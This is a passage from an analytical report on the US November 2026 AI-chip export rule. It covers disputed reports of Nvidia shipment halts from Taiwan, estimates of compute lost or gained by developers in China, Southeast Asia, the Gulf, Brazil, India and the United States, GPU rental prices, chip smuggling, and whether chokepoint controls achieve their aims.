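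### Reports of a wider halt in Taiwan

In early December, the reports spread from buyers in Southeast Asia to factories in Taiwan. *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026), from Thailand Business News, reported on December 5 that Nvidia had told server suppliers and manufacturing partners to halt shipments immediately. On December 6, *輝達傳急令台廠暫停出貨！* (2026), from the Taiwanese site NOWnews, relayed foreign reports that named Compal and Asus, and added that previously approved orders would have to pass a new check.

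Nvidia had given these reports some support on December 4, when it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its quarterly report would be late because of a weakness in its internal financial controls. It also said it would reassess whether controlled products exported from Taiwan had complied with US export rules. EconoTimes describes the weakness as "material", which in accounting means that a significant error in the company's figures could go unnoticed. The review might affect Nvidia's accounts as well as its deliveries, for instance if the company had recorded revenue from sales that lacked a required license.

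Nvidia's filing confirms that the company was reviewing shipments involving Taiwan, but the accounts of the filing don't mention an instruction to stop them.

Asus and Compal responded on December 6 with announcements to investors. Asus said its server business and deliveries were continuing normally under the applicable rules, and that the situation described by foreign online media did not exist. Compal said its server business was operating normally and asked journalists to check their facts. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *鴻海、廣達未獲指示！ NVIDIA出貨傳按暫停、然供應鏈坦言「非全面凍結」* (2026) reported that Foxconn and Quanta, the largest builders of these systems, had received no instruction to pause or delay. Its supply-chain sources said this was "not a full freeze".

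These statements and the reports of a halt can't all be right as worded, but a partial halt would explain most of them. People in the industry told the Central News Agency that Nvidia had stopped deliveries only to customers it had doubts about and was supplying the rest as usual. If Nvidia doubted two of a server maker's fifty customers, the server maker could truthfully call its business normal. Foxconn and Quanta might not have heard of any halt, because they build largely for the big American cloud companies, whose orders are the least likely to raise questions about Chinese ownership.

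The denials deserve more weight than the reports of a complete stop. Asus and Compal issued them in their own names, and a listed company can be punished for false announcements, while the reports relied on unnamed sources. But both companies had an interest in calming their shareholders, and neither announcement rules out a hold on particular customers, though Asus came closest by rejecting the foreign reports outright.

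### A second check on approved orders

The most detailed description of the new check comes from 留政鈺, an analyst who chairs the Taiwanese investment adviser Mega International. He told the Central News Agency that orders which had been approved but not shipped might have to go through Nvidia's Global Trade Compliance review again. He said the customer has to hire an independent accountant to show that neither its money nor its corporate structure has any connection to Chinese capital, and that this usually takes more than eight weeks. A check that began on December 7 would last until at least February 1, 2027.

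Nvidia would be re-reviewing its own approvals, since none of the reports describes BIS as revoking licenses or reopening past decisions. Its review would also be stricter than BIS's rule in one respect, because it would test where a buyer's money came from. BIS requires sellers to look into Chinese ownership and control, but whether a buyer needs a license depends on where its headquarters and ultimate parent are. A Singaporean cloud company that had borrowed from a Chinese bank could satisfy BIS's definition and still fail Nvidia's test.

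留 expects the delay to fall mainly on companies that assemble servers or supply parts for racks, such as cooling systems, slide rails, cases, power supplies, cables and circuit boards. He thinks it would affect chip fabrication, packaging and testing only indirectly. Suppliers for the chips that Amazon and Google design for themselves should see little effect, because those customers are American. This matches the pattern in the disaster studies. The damage also depends on how long the hold lasts, since a cable maker can wait out two weeks more easily than two months.

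A Taiwanese legislator estimated that orders worth NT$970 billion, a little over $30 billion, were at risk. At $4 million a rack, that would be more than 7,500 racks. That seems too much for a hold on a few doubtful customers, and makes more sense as the value of all the orders a broad halt could affect. 黃文清, a strategist at the Taiwanese firm Taishin, was more cautious, saying it would take time to establish how much of the companies' output goes to Southeast Asia and that the effect on them was still unclear. Orders at risk aren't the same as lost sales, because the server makers could deliver many of them later or sell the racks to someone else.

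### Taiwan's own permits

Taiwan is not one of the five countries, so moving a GPU from TSMC to a server factory in Taiwan needs no new US license. The US rule applies when the finished server leaves for a country like Malaysia, but American officials don't inspect it at the port in Taiwan. They depend on the exporter to comply and can punish violations later.

Taiwan's government can stop a shipment at the port. Its Foreign Trade Act requires exporters to get a permit for "strategic high-tech commodities", a list of goods with military uses that Taiwan bases largely on the European Union's list. The government also keeps a list of foreign companies that need extra scrutiny, to which it added the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and SMIC in June 2025. These controls only partly overlap with the American ones. For example, a server could need an American license because of its buyer's customers,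 while the need for a Taiwanese permit depends only on the server and the buyer.

Taiwan plans to align its controls with the US rules. That would make evasion harder, because customs officers could hold a server that lacked the American license. It would also add a second authority that can delay a lawful shipment. The total delay would be the sum of the two waits if an exporter needs Washington's decision before it can apply in Taipei, but only the longer of the two if it can apply to both at once. Taiwan's server makers would probably welcome a clear answer from their own government before a rack leaves the factory, and they could show that answer to Nvidia and their banks.

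### What the law required and what companies chose

By early December, "the halt" had become a name for at least seven different actions, only one of which the rule plainly required.

| Action | Did the rule require it? | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Holding unlicensed deliveries to non-American buyers in the five countries | yes, except for some goods already on their way | Dell and Supermicro told buyers in four of the countries |
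| Holding American companies' orders in those countries | no, if the seller reports the sales | none either way |
| Stopping all server shipments from Taiwan | no | unnamed sources; Asus and Compal deny it |
| Checking doubtful customers again | partly; sellers must investigate ownership but can choose how | industry sources; Nvidia's filing confirms a review |
| Asking for an accountant's proof of funding | no | one analyst's account |
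| Withdrawing credit from Aolani | no | press reports |
| Blocking internet traffic from embargoed countries | no | the cloud provider's own announcement |

The voluntary actions still resulted from the rule. BIS made sellers responsible for knowing who their customers' customers are, gave them three days to prepare and let them choose the procedure. Nvidia also had reason to be careful because Congress was already investigating its sales. A company in that position loses little by holding a doubtful order for two months when another buyer wants the same rack, so the delay mostly harms the customer.

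BIS can release the Southeast Asian orders by granting licenses or by removing a country from the list. BIS approval will not by itself release an order that Nvidia is holding for its own review, or bring back a lender. If Nvidia ended its review, its partners would still need licenses for most buyers in the five countries.

### Which shipments are late

The Southeast Asian orders are the only ones that sellers are known to have told buyers they could not deliver. Nobody has published the number of racks in these orders, their value or the buyers' names. Many of the racks may not be late yet. A rack due in Kuala Lumpur on November 20, for example, would have been 18 days late by December 8, while one due in February could still arrive on time if BIS decides quickly.

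No one has publicly identified a delayed shipment from Taiwan to any other destination. An analyst expects approved orders to be reviewed again, and the legislator's NT$970 billion is an estimate of exposure. Some doubtful customers are probably waiting for servers, given what industry sources told the Central News Agency, but their orders may be the same Southeast Asian ones that Dell and Supermicro had already put on hold.

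Nvidia's delayed quarterly report, due by December 9, can't show how many deliveries stopped, because it covers the three months to October 25, before BIS announced the rule. Nvidia may still use it to explain the review. Taiwan's listed server makers publish their sales every month, so their figures will cover the halts sooner than Nvidia's. Their November sales include only the first 12 days of the rule, so December's, due by January 10, are the first that could show a clear drop. But sales to American customers could offset that drop, even if the server makers shipped no racks to Southeast Asia.

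## Which AI developers lose compute and which gain it

When deliveries stop, a developer at first loses only the growth it had planned, because its existing chips keep running. But if a government restricts renting, a developer can lose rented machines in the middle of a training run. Another customer may then rent those machines, perhaps at a discount. A developer's losses therefore depend mostly on how much compute it owns, whose data centers it rents from and where its parent company is based.

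### When servers arrive three months late

Suppose a developer has 10,000 GPUs and plans to double that over twelve months by adding machines at a steady rate. It would have 15,000 on average, or 131.4 million GPU-hours over the year (15,000 × 8,760). If every delivery comes three months late, it has 10,000 GPUs for the first three months, then grows at the planned rate and ends the year with 17,500. Let *G* be the number of GPUs it planned to add and *d* the delay as a fraction of a year:

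GPU-years lost = G × d × (1 − d/2)

This gives 10,000 × 0.25 × 0.875 = 2,187.5 GPU-years, or about 19.2 million GPU-hours. The calculation assumes the GPUs are equally fast, run around the clock and stay in service all year. The loss depends heavily on the delivery schedule.

| What happens | GPU-hours lost in the year | Share of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Steady deliveries, all three months late | 19.2 million | 14.6% |
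| One batch of 10,000 arrives in month nine instead of month six | 21.9 million | 16.7% |
| Steady deliveries stop for three months, then all the missing machines arrive at once | 2.7 million | 2.1% |

The developer loses seven times as much compute in the first case as in the last, although deliveries stop for three months in both. The last case assumes that the supplier keeps the undelivered machines in a warehouse and that the site can install 2,500 GPUs at once. If the supplier sells the machines to someone else, as many would in a tight market, the developer's loss is closer to that in the first case.

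A ban on remote access reduces compute sooner than late deliveries do. If the same developer rents 3,000 of its original 10,000 GPUs and has to give them up on the first day, its compute falls 30 percent that day, whereas with late deliveries it never falls below 10,000 GPUs. Over the year, the ban takes away 26.3 million GPU-hours, even if the developer's orders all arrive on time.

Spare stock gives cloud providers little protection against a missed delivery. JPMorgan estimates that they hold only two to three weeks' worth of AI chips, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026), so a typical provider would run out of chips to install within a month. Leaving data center space empty also costs money. Phillips Robins estimates in *The Compute Coalition* that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt data center in the United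 States more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 percent of its value. A three-month delay would cost about $125 million if the loss is proportional to the length of the delay.

### Chinese laboratories that rent abroad

Chinese companies have increasingly rented Nvidia's best chips in other countries since 2022. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centers supply roughly 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the share at 23 percent in 2026, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). About two-thirds of this rented compute is in Southeast Asia, so the region probably supplies 15 to 20 percent of all the AI compute Chinese firms use.

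Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected the compute that Chinese companies rent overseas to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, when it would make up 32 percent of their total compute. These projections imply that the total would grow from about 4.3 million H100-equivalents to 8.75 million over that year. If overseas rental stays at one million, Chinese companies will have about 21 percent less compute in 2027 than projected, but 60 percent more than in 2026. If they lose all their overseas compute, they will have 32 percent less than projected and 37 percent more than in 2026.

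Chinese developers' total compute still grows in the second outcome, but that outcome may be too optimistic. The projection dates from before Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China, so compute in China could grow more slowly than projected. The starting total is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips and 2.8 million by estimating workloads. If those lower totals are right for late 2026, Chinese firms rent more than a third of their compute abroad.

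Losses of compute vary widely between companies. Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, expects to go a year or longer between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each model needs about the same amount of compute and compute alone sets the pace, doubling the interval implies that Moonshot would lose half its compute. That loss is well above the national average, as might be expected of a young company with few data centers of its own. But the estimate assumes a complete cutoff, and the company has reason to emphasize the harm while governments are still negotiating.

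Moonshot has already given up a $150 million contract to rent Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China* (2026). At $7.19 an hour, a late-November market price for the B300 (a Blackwell Ultra chip), $150 million would rent about 2,400 GPUs for a year. A data center that rented Moonshot that many GPUs would far exceed the rule's threshold.

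The delay at Z.ai, another Chinese laboratory, is weaker evidence because it began before the new chip rule. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The rule could still push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says matches models three or four times as large. Better design can make up for some of a laboratory's shortage of compute.

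Large companies have more protection than start-ups. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba own data centers in China, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent from these rivals. Even so, Tencent said that reduced access could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model, and Alibaba said that it might scale back its long-term data center plans.

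Neither reservations nor stockpiles help much. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Chinese firms hurried to reserve capacity abroad before the rule came out. But the data center still needs a license, so a reservation may protect them only until the February deadline for existing providers. Nvidia had also begun to limit these rentals before the government acted. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes a 51 percent non-Chinese quota for its overseas cloud partners.

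Chips made in China can't quickly fill the gap. Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55 to 75 percent below an H100, according to Garcia Herrero, so replacing a million H100s would take 2.2 to 4 million of them. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, is running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as the AI laboratory DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

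A faster remedy is for Beijing to admit the 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 does as many operations per second as an H100, so these chips would replace about 60 percent of the compute Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese laboratories can also still rent compute inside the United States, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. Relying on data centers in the United States leaves them exposed to changes in American policy.

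### Clouds and developers in Southeast Asia

Cloud providers in Southeast Asia aren't receiving new racks, and they may also lose their largest customers because of the rule. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, with the share above 45 percent in Malaysia and Thailand. The four-country figure would be 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. These figures cover all data center capacity, only some of which holds AI chips, so the Chinese share of AI compute could be higher or lower.

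The region's companies also depend more on banks than American ones do. Companies that built for their own use own 16 percent of the region's data center capacity, compared with 48 percent in the United States. Most of the rest is colocation, in which an operator rents out space, power and cooling. Operators fund most of the construction with bank loans. A hyperscaler can cover the cost of an empty data hall from its profits, but a colocation company needs the rent to repay its lenders.

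According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that one bank had declined to lend to a Malaysian project that the operator Digital Halo runs for Alibaba, and that a Thai project serving Tencent was also in difficulty. The loans for the two projects are $372 million and $300 million, respectively. With the roughly $500 million for Aolani's ByteDance project, the total is about $1.2 billion, or 2.4 percent of the $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans shared among several banks) that data centers in the region have raised since 2023. The reported trouble so far affects a small part of the industry, but other banks may have turned projects down without anyone reporting it.

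Malaysia has the most to lose. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026). Its government has told 117 approved data center projects to comply with the US rule. Few of these projects will have long-term protection against a missed delivery. A provider that cancels its order and later reorders waits 26 to 40 weeks for a new B300, the Taiwanese newspaper China Times reported.

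Local developers might gain compute for a while. A Malaysian provider that loses a Chinese tenant still has working GPUs and a loan to repay, so it may offer lower prices to a university in Kuala Lumpur or a start-up in Singapore, neither of which needs a license to rent from it. But there is no public report of a local developer getting such a deal, and most local developers are too small to fill a data hall built for ByteDance. They would lose compute later if providers can't replace aging chips or raise money for new sites.

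### The Gulf's six-month wait

Gulf buyers waited a long time for approvals in 2025. During President Trump's visit to the region that May, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and most of the rest to American companies building there. The same week, Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, announced plans for an initial 18,000 Nvidia chips.

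The Commerce Department did not authorize sales to G42 and Humain until November 19, 2025, about six months after the two announcements. It limited each company to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, the fastest chips Nvidia was then shipping. G42's limit was about a third of the yearly number in the May agreement. Microsoft did better. It said it had received licenses in September to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s (an older Nvidia chip) to its data centers in the Emirates. It already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under earlier licenses, and those chips kept running throughout.

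If 18,000 chips had been ready to run in May, a six-month wait would have meant losing 79 million GPU-hours. The actual loss was probably much smaller because much of the data center space wasn't ready, and a license can arrive months late without reducing anyone's compute if the building is late too. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the large campus that G42 is building for OpenAI and others, were due to open only in 2026.

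By late 2026 the Gulf was in a better position than Southeast Asia. BIS had removed the license requirement for some exports to the Emirates in July, and the November rule added neither Gulf country to its list. Gulf buyers also have money and electricity, so they are plausible customers for racks that can't go to Malaysia. But no one has reported such a sale, and a Gulf data center that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies would need a license, as it would elsewhere.

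### Brazil and India

Brazil has far fewer AI data centers than Malaysia but is on the same list, so American clouds can install new AI chips there more easily than Brazilian-owned clouds can. Most Brazilian AI developers rent compute and can rent it from an American cloud, so few will notice a missed delivery to a local provider. Over time, Brazilian clouds may fall behind and developers may become more dependent on American ones.

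Price is a more immediate problem for a small developer, which often rents by the hour without a long-term contract. Between early September and early December 2026, the rent for an Nvidia B200 rose from $5.52 to $6.62 an hour in one index and from $6.38 to $8.92 in another. A developer with a fixed budget could buy 17 to 28 percent fewer hours, even though none of its deliveries were late. Most of that period came before the November rule, so the rule can't explain most of the increase.

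Developers that only use AI models saw their prices fall instead. Phillips reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026) that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge for their models, fell in 2026 while the price of GPU rental rose. He attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A Brazilian company that builds a legal assistant on someone else's model therefore paid less, while a Brazilian laboratory that rents GPUs to train its own model paid more. If the laboratory sold access to its model, it would also have had to compete with the falling token prices.

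India is not on the list, so Indian-owned clouds can buy chips that Malaysian ones can't. Indian start-ups and researchers can also rent from a pool of about 38,000 GPUs at a government-subsidized rate of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The subsidy protects them from rising prices while it lasts, but it wouldn't provide more GPUs if deliveries to India stopped.

### American laboratories and cloud companies

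American developers are the best protected from a freeze. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from the largest clouds on multi-year contracts, and American buyers are exempt from the new license requirement for the five countries. A stoppage at the server factories in Taiwan would still affect them quickly, since even large clouds keep little stock.

They could gain compute by renting or buying the machines that Chinese customers give up, or by receiving new racks originally meant for Asian clouds.

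Cloud companies in Asia that had been selling to Tencent and other Chinese firms have spare capacity and are "trying to broker it into the US", according to Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, notes that Jain named neither sellers nor buyers. His statement is some evidence that capacity is on offer, but not that any American laboratory has taken it. Jain also has a financial interest in capacity being traded.

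The evidence for sales of used chips is weaker. Nanos and colleagues write that data center operators with Chinese tenants are "reportedly" trying to sell their Nvidia chips. An American company would be the easiest buyer, because the rule's exemption for American companies also covers transfers within Malaysia.

American buyers may be receiving new racks meant for Southeast Asia. This is a reasonable inference, since the model of a closed destination predicts it and buyers were waiting. But neither Nvidia nor any server maker has announced a redirected order, and no American cloud provider has reported early deliveries.

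Any gain for other customers would be modest. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially. If Chinese companies rented one million of those and gave them all up, other customers would have 9 million instead of 8 million, a gain of about an eighth. The rental market grew in 2026, so the percentage gain would be smaller.

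Some American developers may already have more compute than they can use, which would make extra capacity from Asia worth less to them. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, argues that the curbs could free chips for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. But he also reports that Anthropic was handing back rented chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Brokers described AI start-ups quietly looking for others to take over their servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

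### Rental prices in 2026

If a lot of Chinese-rented compute had reached other customers, rents should have fallen. The available indexes disagree on whether they did.

| Chip | Index | Earlier price per GPU-hour | Later price per GPU-hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Liquid Compute | $7.72, end of October | $7.19, November 24 | −7% |
| B300 | implied price, EconoTimes | about $11.51, November 21 | $10.85, November 28 | −5.7% |
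| B200 | implied price, EconoTimes | about $9.09, November 21 | $9.52, November 28 | +4.7% |
| B200 | Ornn | $6.38, early September | $8.92, early December | +40% |
| B200 | SemiAnalysis | $5.52, early September | $6.62, early December | +20% |

The Ornn and SemiAnalysis figures come from Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. The November 21 prices are calculated from the weekly changes in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

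Two indexes can give very different prices for the same chip. In late November, the B300's price was 51 percent higher in one index than in another. Prices differ partly because the indexes use different methods. In mid-October, the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge* (2026). Customers who negotiate or commit for longer usually pay less than the advertised price. Tracking changes within one index is therefore more informative than comparing two.

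Both B300 indexes fell after the rule, which fits Jain's account of spare capacity in Asia. But Rubin systems were also reaching customers, which would lower rents for the previous generation anyway, and SpaceX was cutting its prices. The fall looks small over a longer period, since the B300 still rented for 58 percent more after the drop than the $4.55 recorded a year earlier on Liquid Compute's index.

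Companies that track the market saw little effect. Ornn's head of markets reported a small, one-time dip in on-demand prices when the rule arrived, and the head of research at Silicon Data, another index company, saw no evidence that it affected demand. The chief executive of the cloud company General Compute estimated that perhaps one gigawatt of capacity would return to the market, too little to cause a large glut. One gigawatt would power about 500,000 GPUs at 2 kilowatts each. If each GPU is twice as fast as an H100, that equals the one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies were thought to rent.

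Inside China, however, prices rose. Downing reported black-market prices of $2.8 million for a B300 rack on November 9, and Stan reported that a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market by November 25. The two reports may not describe identical machines. Still, we would expect prices to rise in Shenzhen and rents to fall elsewhere if compute were becoming scarcer for Chinese buyers and slightly easier for others to get.

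Other buyers may not take all the chips that Chinese companies, and the companies that rent compute to them, can no longer use. Investment bank researchers predicted that the new rules could cut Nvidia's revenue by as much as $66 billion in 2027. Nvidia would lose almost nothing if it sold all those chips to other buyers, so a loss near that size would mean that it had failed to sell many of them or had made fewer.

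December's prices can't show who has lost or gained compute, because many Chinese customers may keep their machines until the February deadline. Garcia Herrero suggests watching Malaysia's server imports, canceled leases and American licenses for Chinese tenants. These should show more clearly who has lost capacity. A signed lease between an American company and one of the affected data centers would be the first direct evidence of who has gained capacity.

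## Whether control of a bottleneck achieves its purpose

A licensing rule can leave Chinese laboratories with less compute and still fail, because compute is only a means to something else. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China, welcomed the November 2026 rule, saying it would keep chips "out of ill-intentioned hands" and help protect America's lead in AI, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Denying someone a capability requires stopping them from ever reaching a certain level, while protecting a lead only requires making them reach it later.

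The argument for using export approvals as a lever has five premises:

1. Leading AI systems need advanced chips in large numbers.
2. Those chips pass through a few stages that a few governments can control.
3. Those governments can detect chips that go to forbidden users.
4. The target can't find substitutes in time.
5. The gain is greater than the harm to other buyers and to the controlling country's own companies.

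Each premise can be partly true. For example, if smugglers supply a third of the chips a country wants, the controls may still deny it much of the rest.

### Doing more with fewer chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments would choose to control chips. Developers build AI from data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. A chip is a physical object, so whoever holds it can shut others out, and two people can't use the same capacity at once. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of power, so the training is fairly easy to detect and measure.

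The usual objection is that developers keep learning to do more with the same hardware. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which the company says matches models three or four times its size, is a recent example. A simple formula shows how quickly such improvements can make up for missing chips:

t = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

Here *R* is the compute a developer would have had divided by the compute it has, *g* is the factor by which efficiency grows each year, and *t* is the number of years the developer needs to reach the level it had planned for today. If efficiency triples every year (an assumed rate), a developer that loses half its compute catches up in about eight months, and one that loses nine-tenths takes about two years. If Chinese companies lost all the compute they rent abroad, they would have 32 percent less in 2027 than projected, which at the same rate is a delay of only about four months.

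American developers use the same efficiency improvements as restricted developers, so a laboratory with ten times as many chips keeps its advantage. Finding better methods also takes experiments, which need chips. Efficiency therefore does little to weaken a policy that aims to protect a lead, but it is a much bigger problem for a policy that aims to keep a developer from ever reaching a certain level of capability, because the developer still gets there a few months or years late.

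Sastry and colleagues also point out that running a single copy of a finished model takes relatively little compute, and that thieves can steal a model's weights if its developer doesn't publish them. A chip shortage can slow the training of new models and limit how many people or automated agents use them, but it won't stop a small group that has a copy of a finished model from running it.

### Dependence in both directions

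*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a government can use a trade network as a weapon. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines this as exploiting one's position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it. Companies build networks around a few hubs because hubs are efficient. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

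A government needs legal authority over the hub and institutions that let it use that authority. Farrell and Newman compare two networks. The United States and its allies could both monitor and block the messages that banks send each other about payments. On the internet, the United States could gather information from American companies but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. For AI chips, Washington has the authority, through the foreign direct product rule, and an agency to use it, BIS.

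US export controls still depend on help from other governments. *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (The Business Times, June 2026) reported that unauthorized exports of AI chips to China were not a crime in Taiwan, and that Taiwan's leaders were uneasy about restricting such a valuable industry. A Taiwanese exporter that broke the US rule might therefore lose access to American technology without having committed a crime at home.

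Other scholars doubt that hubs give one country such an advantage. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom Farrell and Newman criticize, argue that dependence runs both ways and that imbalances shrink over time. China's mineral licenses support the claim that dependence is mutual, and they appear to have won China a concession. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, which brought in Nexperia through its Chinese owner. China responded with broad controls on rare earths. After Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a truce on October 30, Washington suspended the ownership rule for a year (Khalid 2026, *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*).

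China's retaliation limited how far Washington would go, but the suspension did not cover the controls on AI chips, which are Washington's main source of leverage. China's mineral restrictions may also be getting harder to use, because buyers who expect another interruption can stockpile minerals cheaply and pay for new sources, while China can't stockpile chips that Nvidia hasn't designed yet.

Farrell and Newman expect hubs to last because users gain from joining a network that everyone else already uses. This explains the banks' messaging system better than it explains chip factories. A bank gains nothing from a rival network that no other bank has joined, but a Chinese laboratory can use a Chinese chip even if nobody else does. Chip production is concentrated mainly because large, experienced factories make better chips at lower cost, and a government can subsidize a worse factory indefinitely.

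### Chips that disappear after the sale

Unlike the payment hub, which handles messages every time someone sends money, TSMC handles each chip only once. The chip may then be used for years where TSMC cannot monitor it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls assume governments can check who uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent compute, but the controls themselves do not give governments these abilities.

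Evidence of illegal chip exports can emerge years after they begin. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper that proposes using mobile networks to authorize chips, describes two cases in California. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people with sending controlled Nvidia GPUs to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged exports had begun almost three years earlier, in October 2022. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business, on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers went to China by similar routes, with false paperwork about the final user. In both cases, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records. A conviction may deter others, but it doesn't recover chips already in China.

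Total smuggling is much larger than those two cases. *5G CATS* cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia GPUs reached forbidden destinations in three months of 2025, a little over a fifth of what Nvidia earned from the H20 in a quarter when it could still sell that chip in China. Epoch AI's middle estimate was that smuggled chips made up about a third of compute in China by the end of that year. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia acknowledged in December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

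What happened at Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia from 2022 to 2025, is less clear. US officials have accused a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

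Neither the accusation nor the imports prove that chips went to forbidden users, because until November 2026 a company without a Chinese parent could buy chips for Malaysia and lawfully rent them to Chinese customers there. To tell smuggling from legal business, investigators would have to establish who owned the company, count its machines and match their serial numbers with the import records.

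Defenders of the controls can reply that smuggling is expensive. A B300 server sold for as much as $3.4 million in Shenzhen in November 2026, which is good evidence that the controls restrict supply, because the price would have been lower if smugglers could meet demand. But leading laboratories and military users can probably outbid other buyers for the chips that get through, so the controls may hit ordinary Chinese companies hardest.

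Governments can monitor rented chips more easily than sold ones because the customer needs the provider's ongoing permission to use them. A provider can cut off a customer within minutes of learning that it is forbidden. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Chinese companies already use Nvidia hardware in data centers on American soil, and that the Commerce Department allowed this under both Biden and Trump. The arrangement gives Washington far more control than it has over a server in Shenzhen, but it also gives Chinese developers the compute that the export rules are meant to deny them.

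### Huawei and the time it takes to catch up

China's main substitute for Nvidia's chips comes from Huawei. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, has no EUV machines because the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. SMIC can make fine circuits with older machines by exposing the same layer several times. The extra steps take machine time and create more chances for defects, so each factory produces fewer good chips. SMIC is already running at almost full capacity.

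Memory may be an even tighter limit, because the United States has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China since December 2024. Huawei said in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 chips would use memory of its own design, but it still needs a manufacturer that can produce that memory in large quantities.

Slower chips also need more memory for the same amount of computing. Replacing a million H100s would take 2.2 to 4 million Huawei or Cambricon chips. Assuming four HBM stacks per chip, those would need 8.8 to 16 million stacks, compared with five million for the H100s. China would therefore need far more of one of the parts it finds hardest to get.

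These limits may not last. TSMC says it takes more than five years to bring a manufacturing process from development to volume production. A Chinese project that began when the controls did, in October 2022, would reach volume production in late 2027 at the earliest. China also has to develop many of the machines, which should add time, but its government can pay for factories that lose money. The controls probably give the United States several years in which Huawei can't match Nvidia's output, but they also shorten that period by giving every Chinese chip company a protected home market.

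Some critics conclude that Washington should sell China more chips to keep it dependent. This advice fared poorly with the H200, because Beijing restricted imports even after BIS had approved sales. Approving sales can't keep China dependent if its government is determined to end that dependence.

Unpredictable licensing can even push allies toward Chinese suppliers. In 2025 Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the best memory companies in the world, lost their standing permission to bring American tools into their factories in China, and Washington later replaced it with annual licenses. By August 2026 both companies were testing tools from the Chinese manufacturer Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, according to a Japan Times report that Khalid cites. Neither had decided to use them on a large scale.

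### What exporters lose

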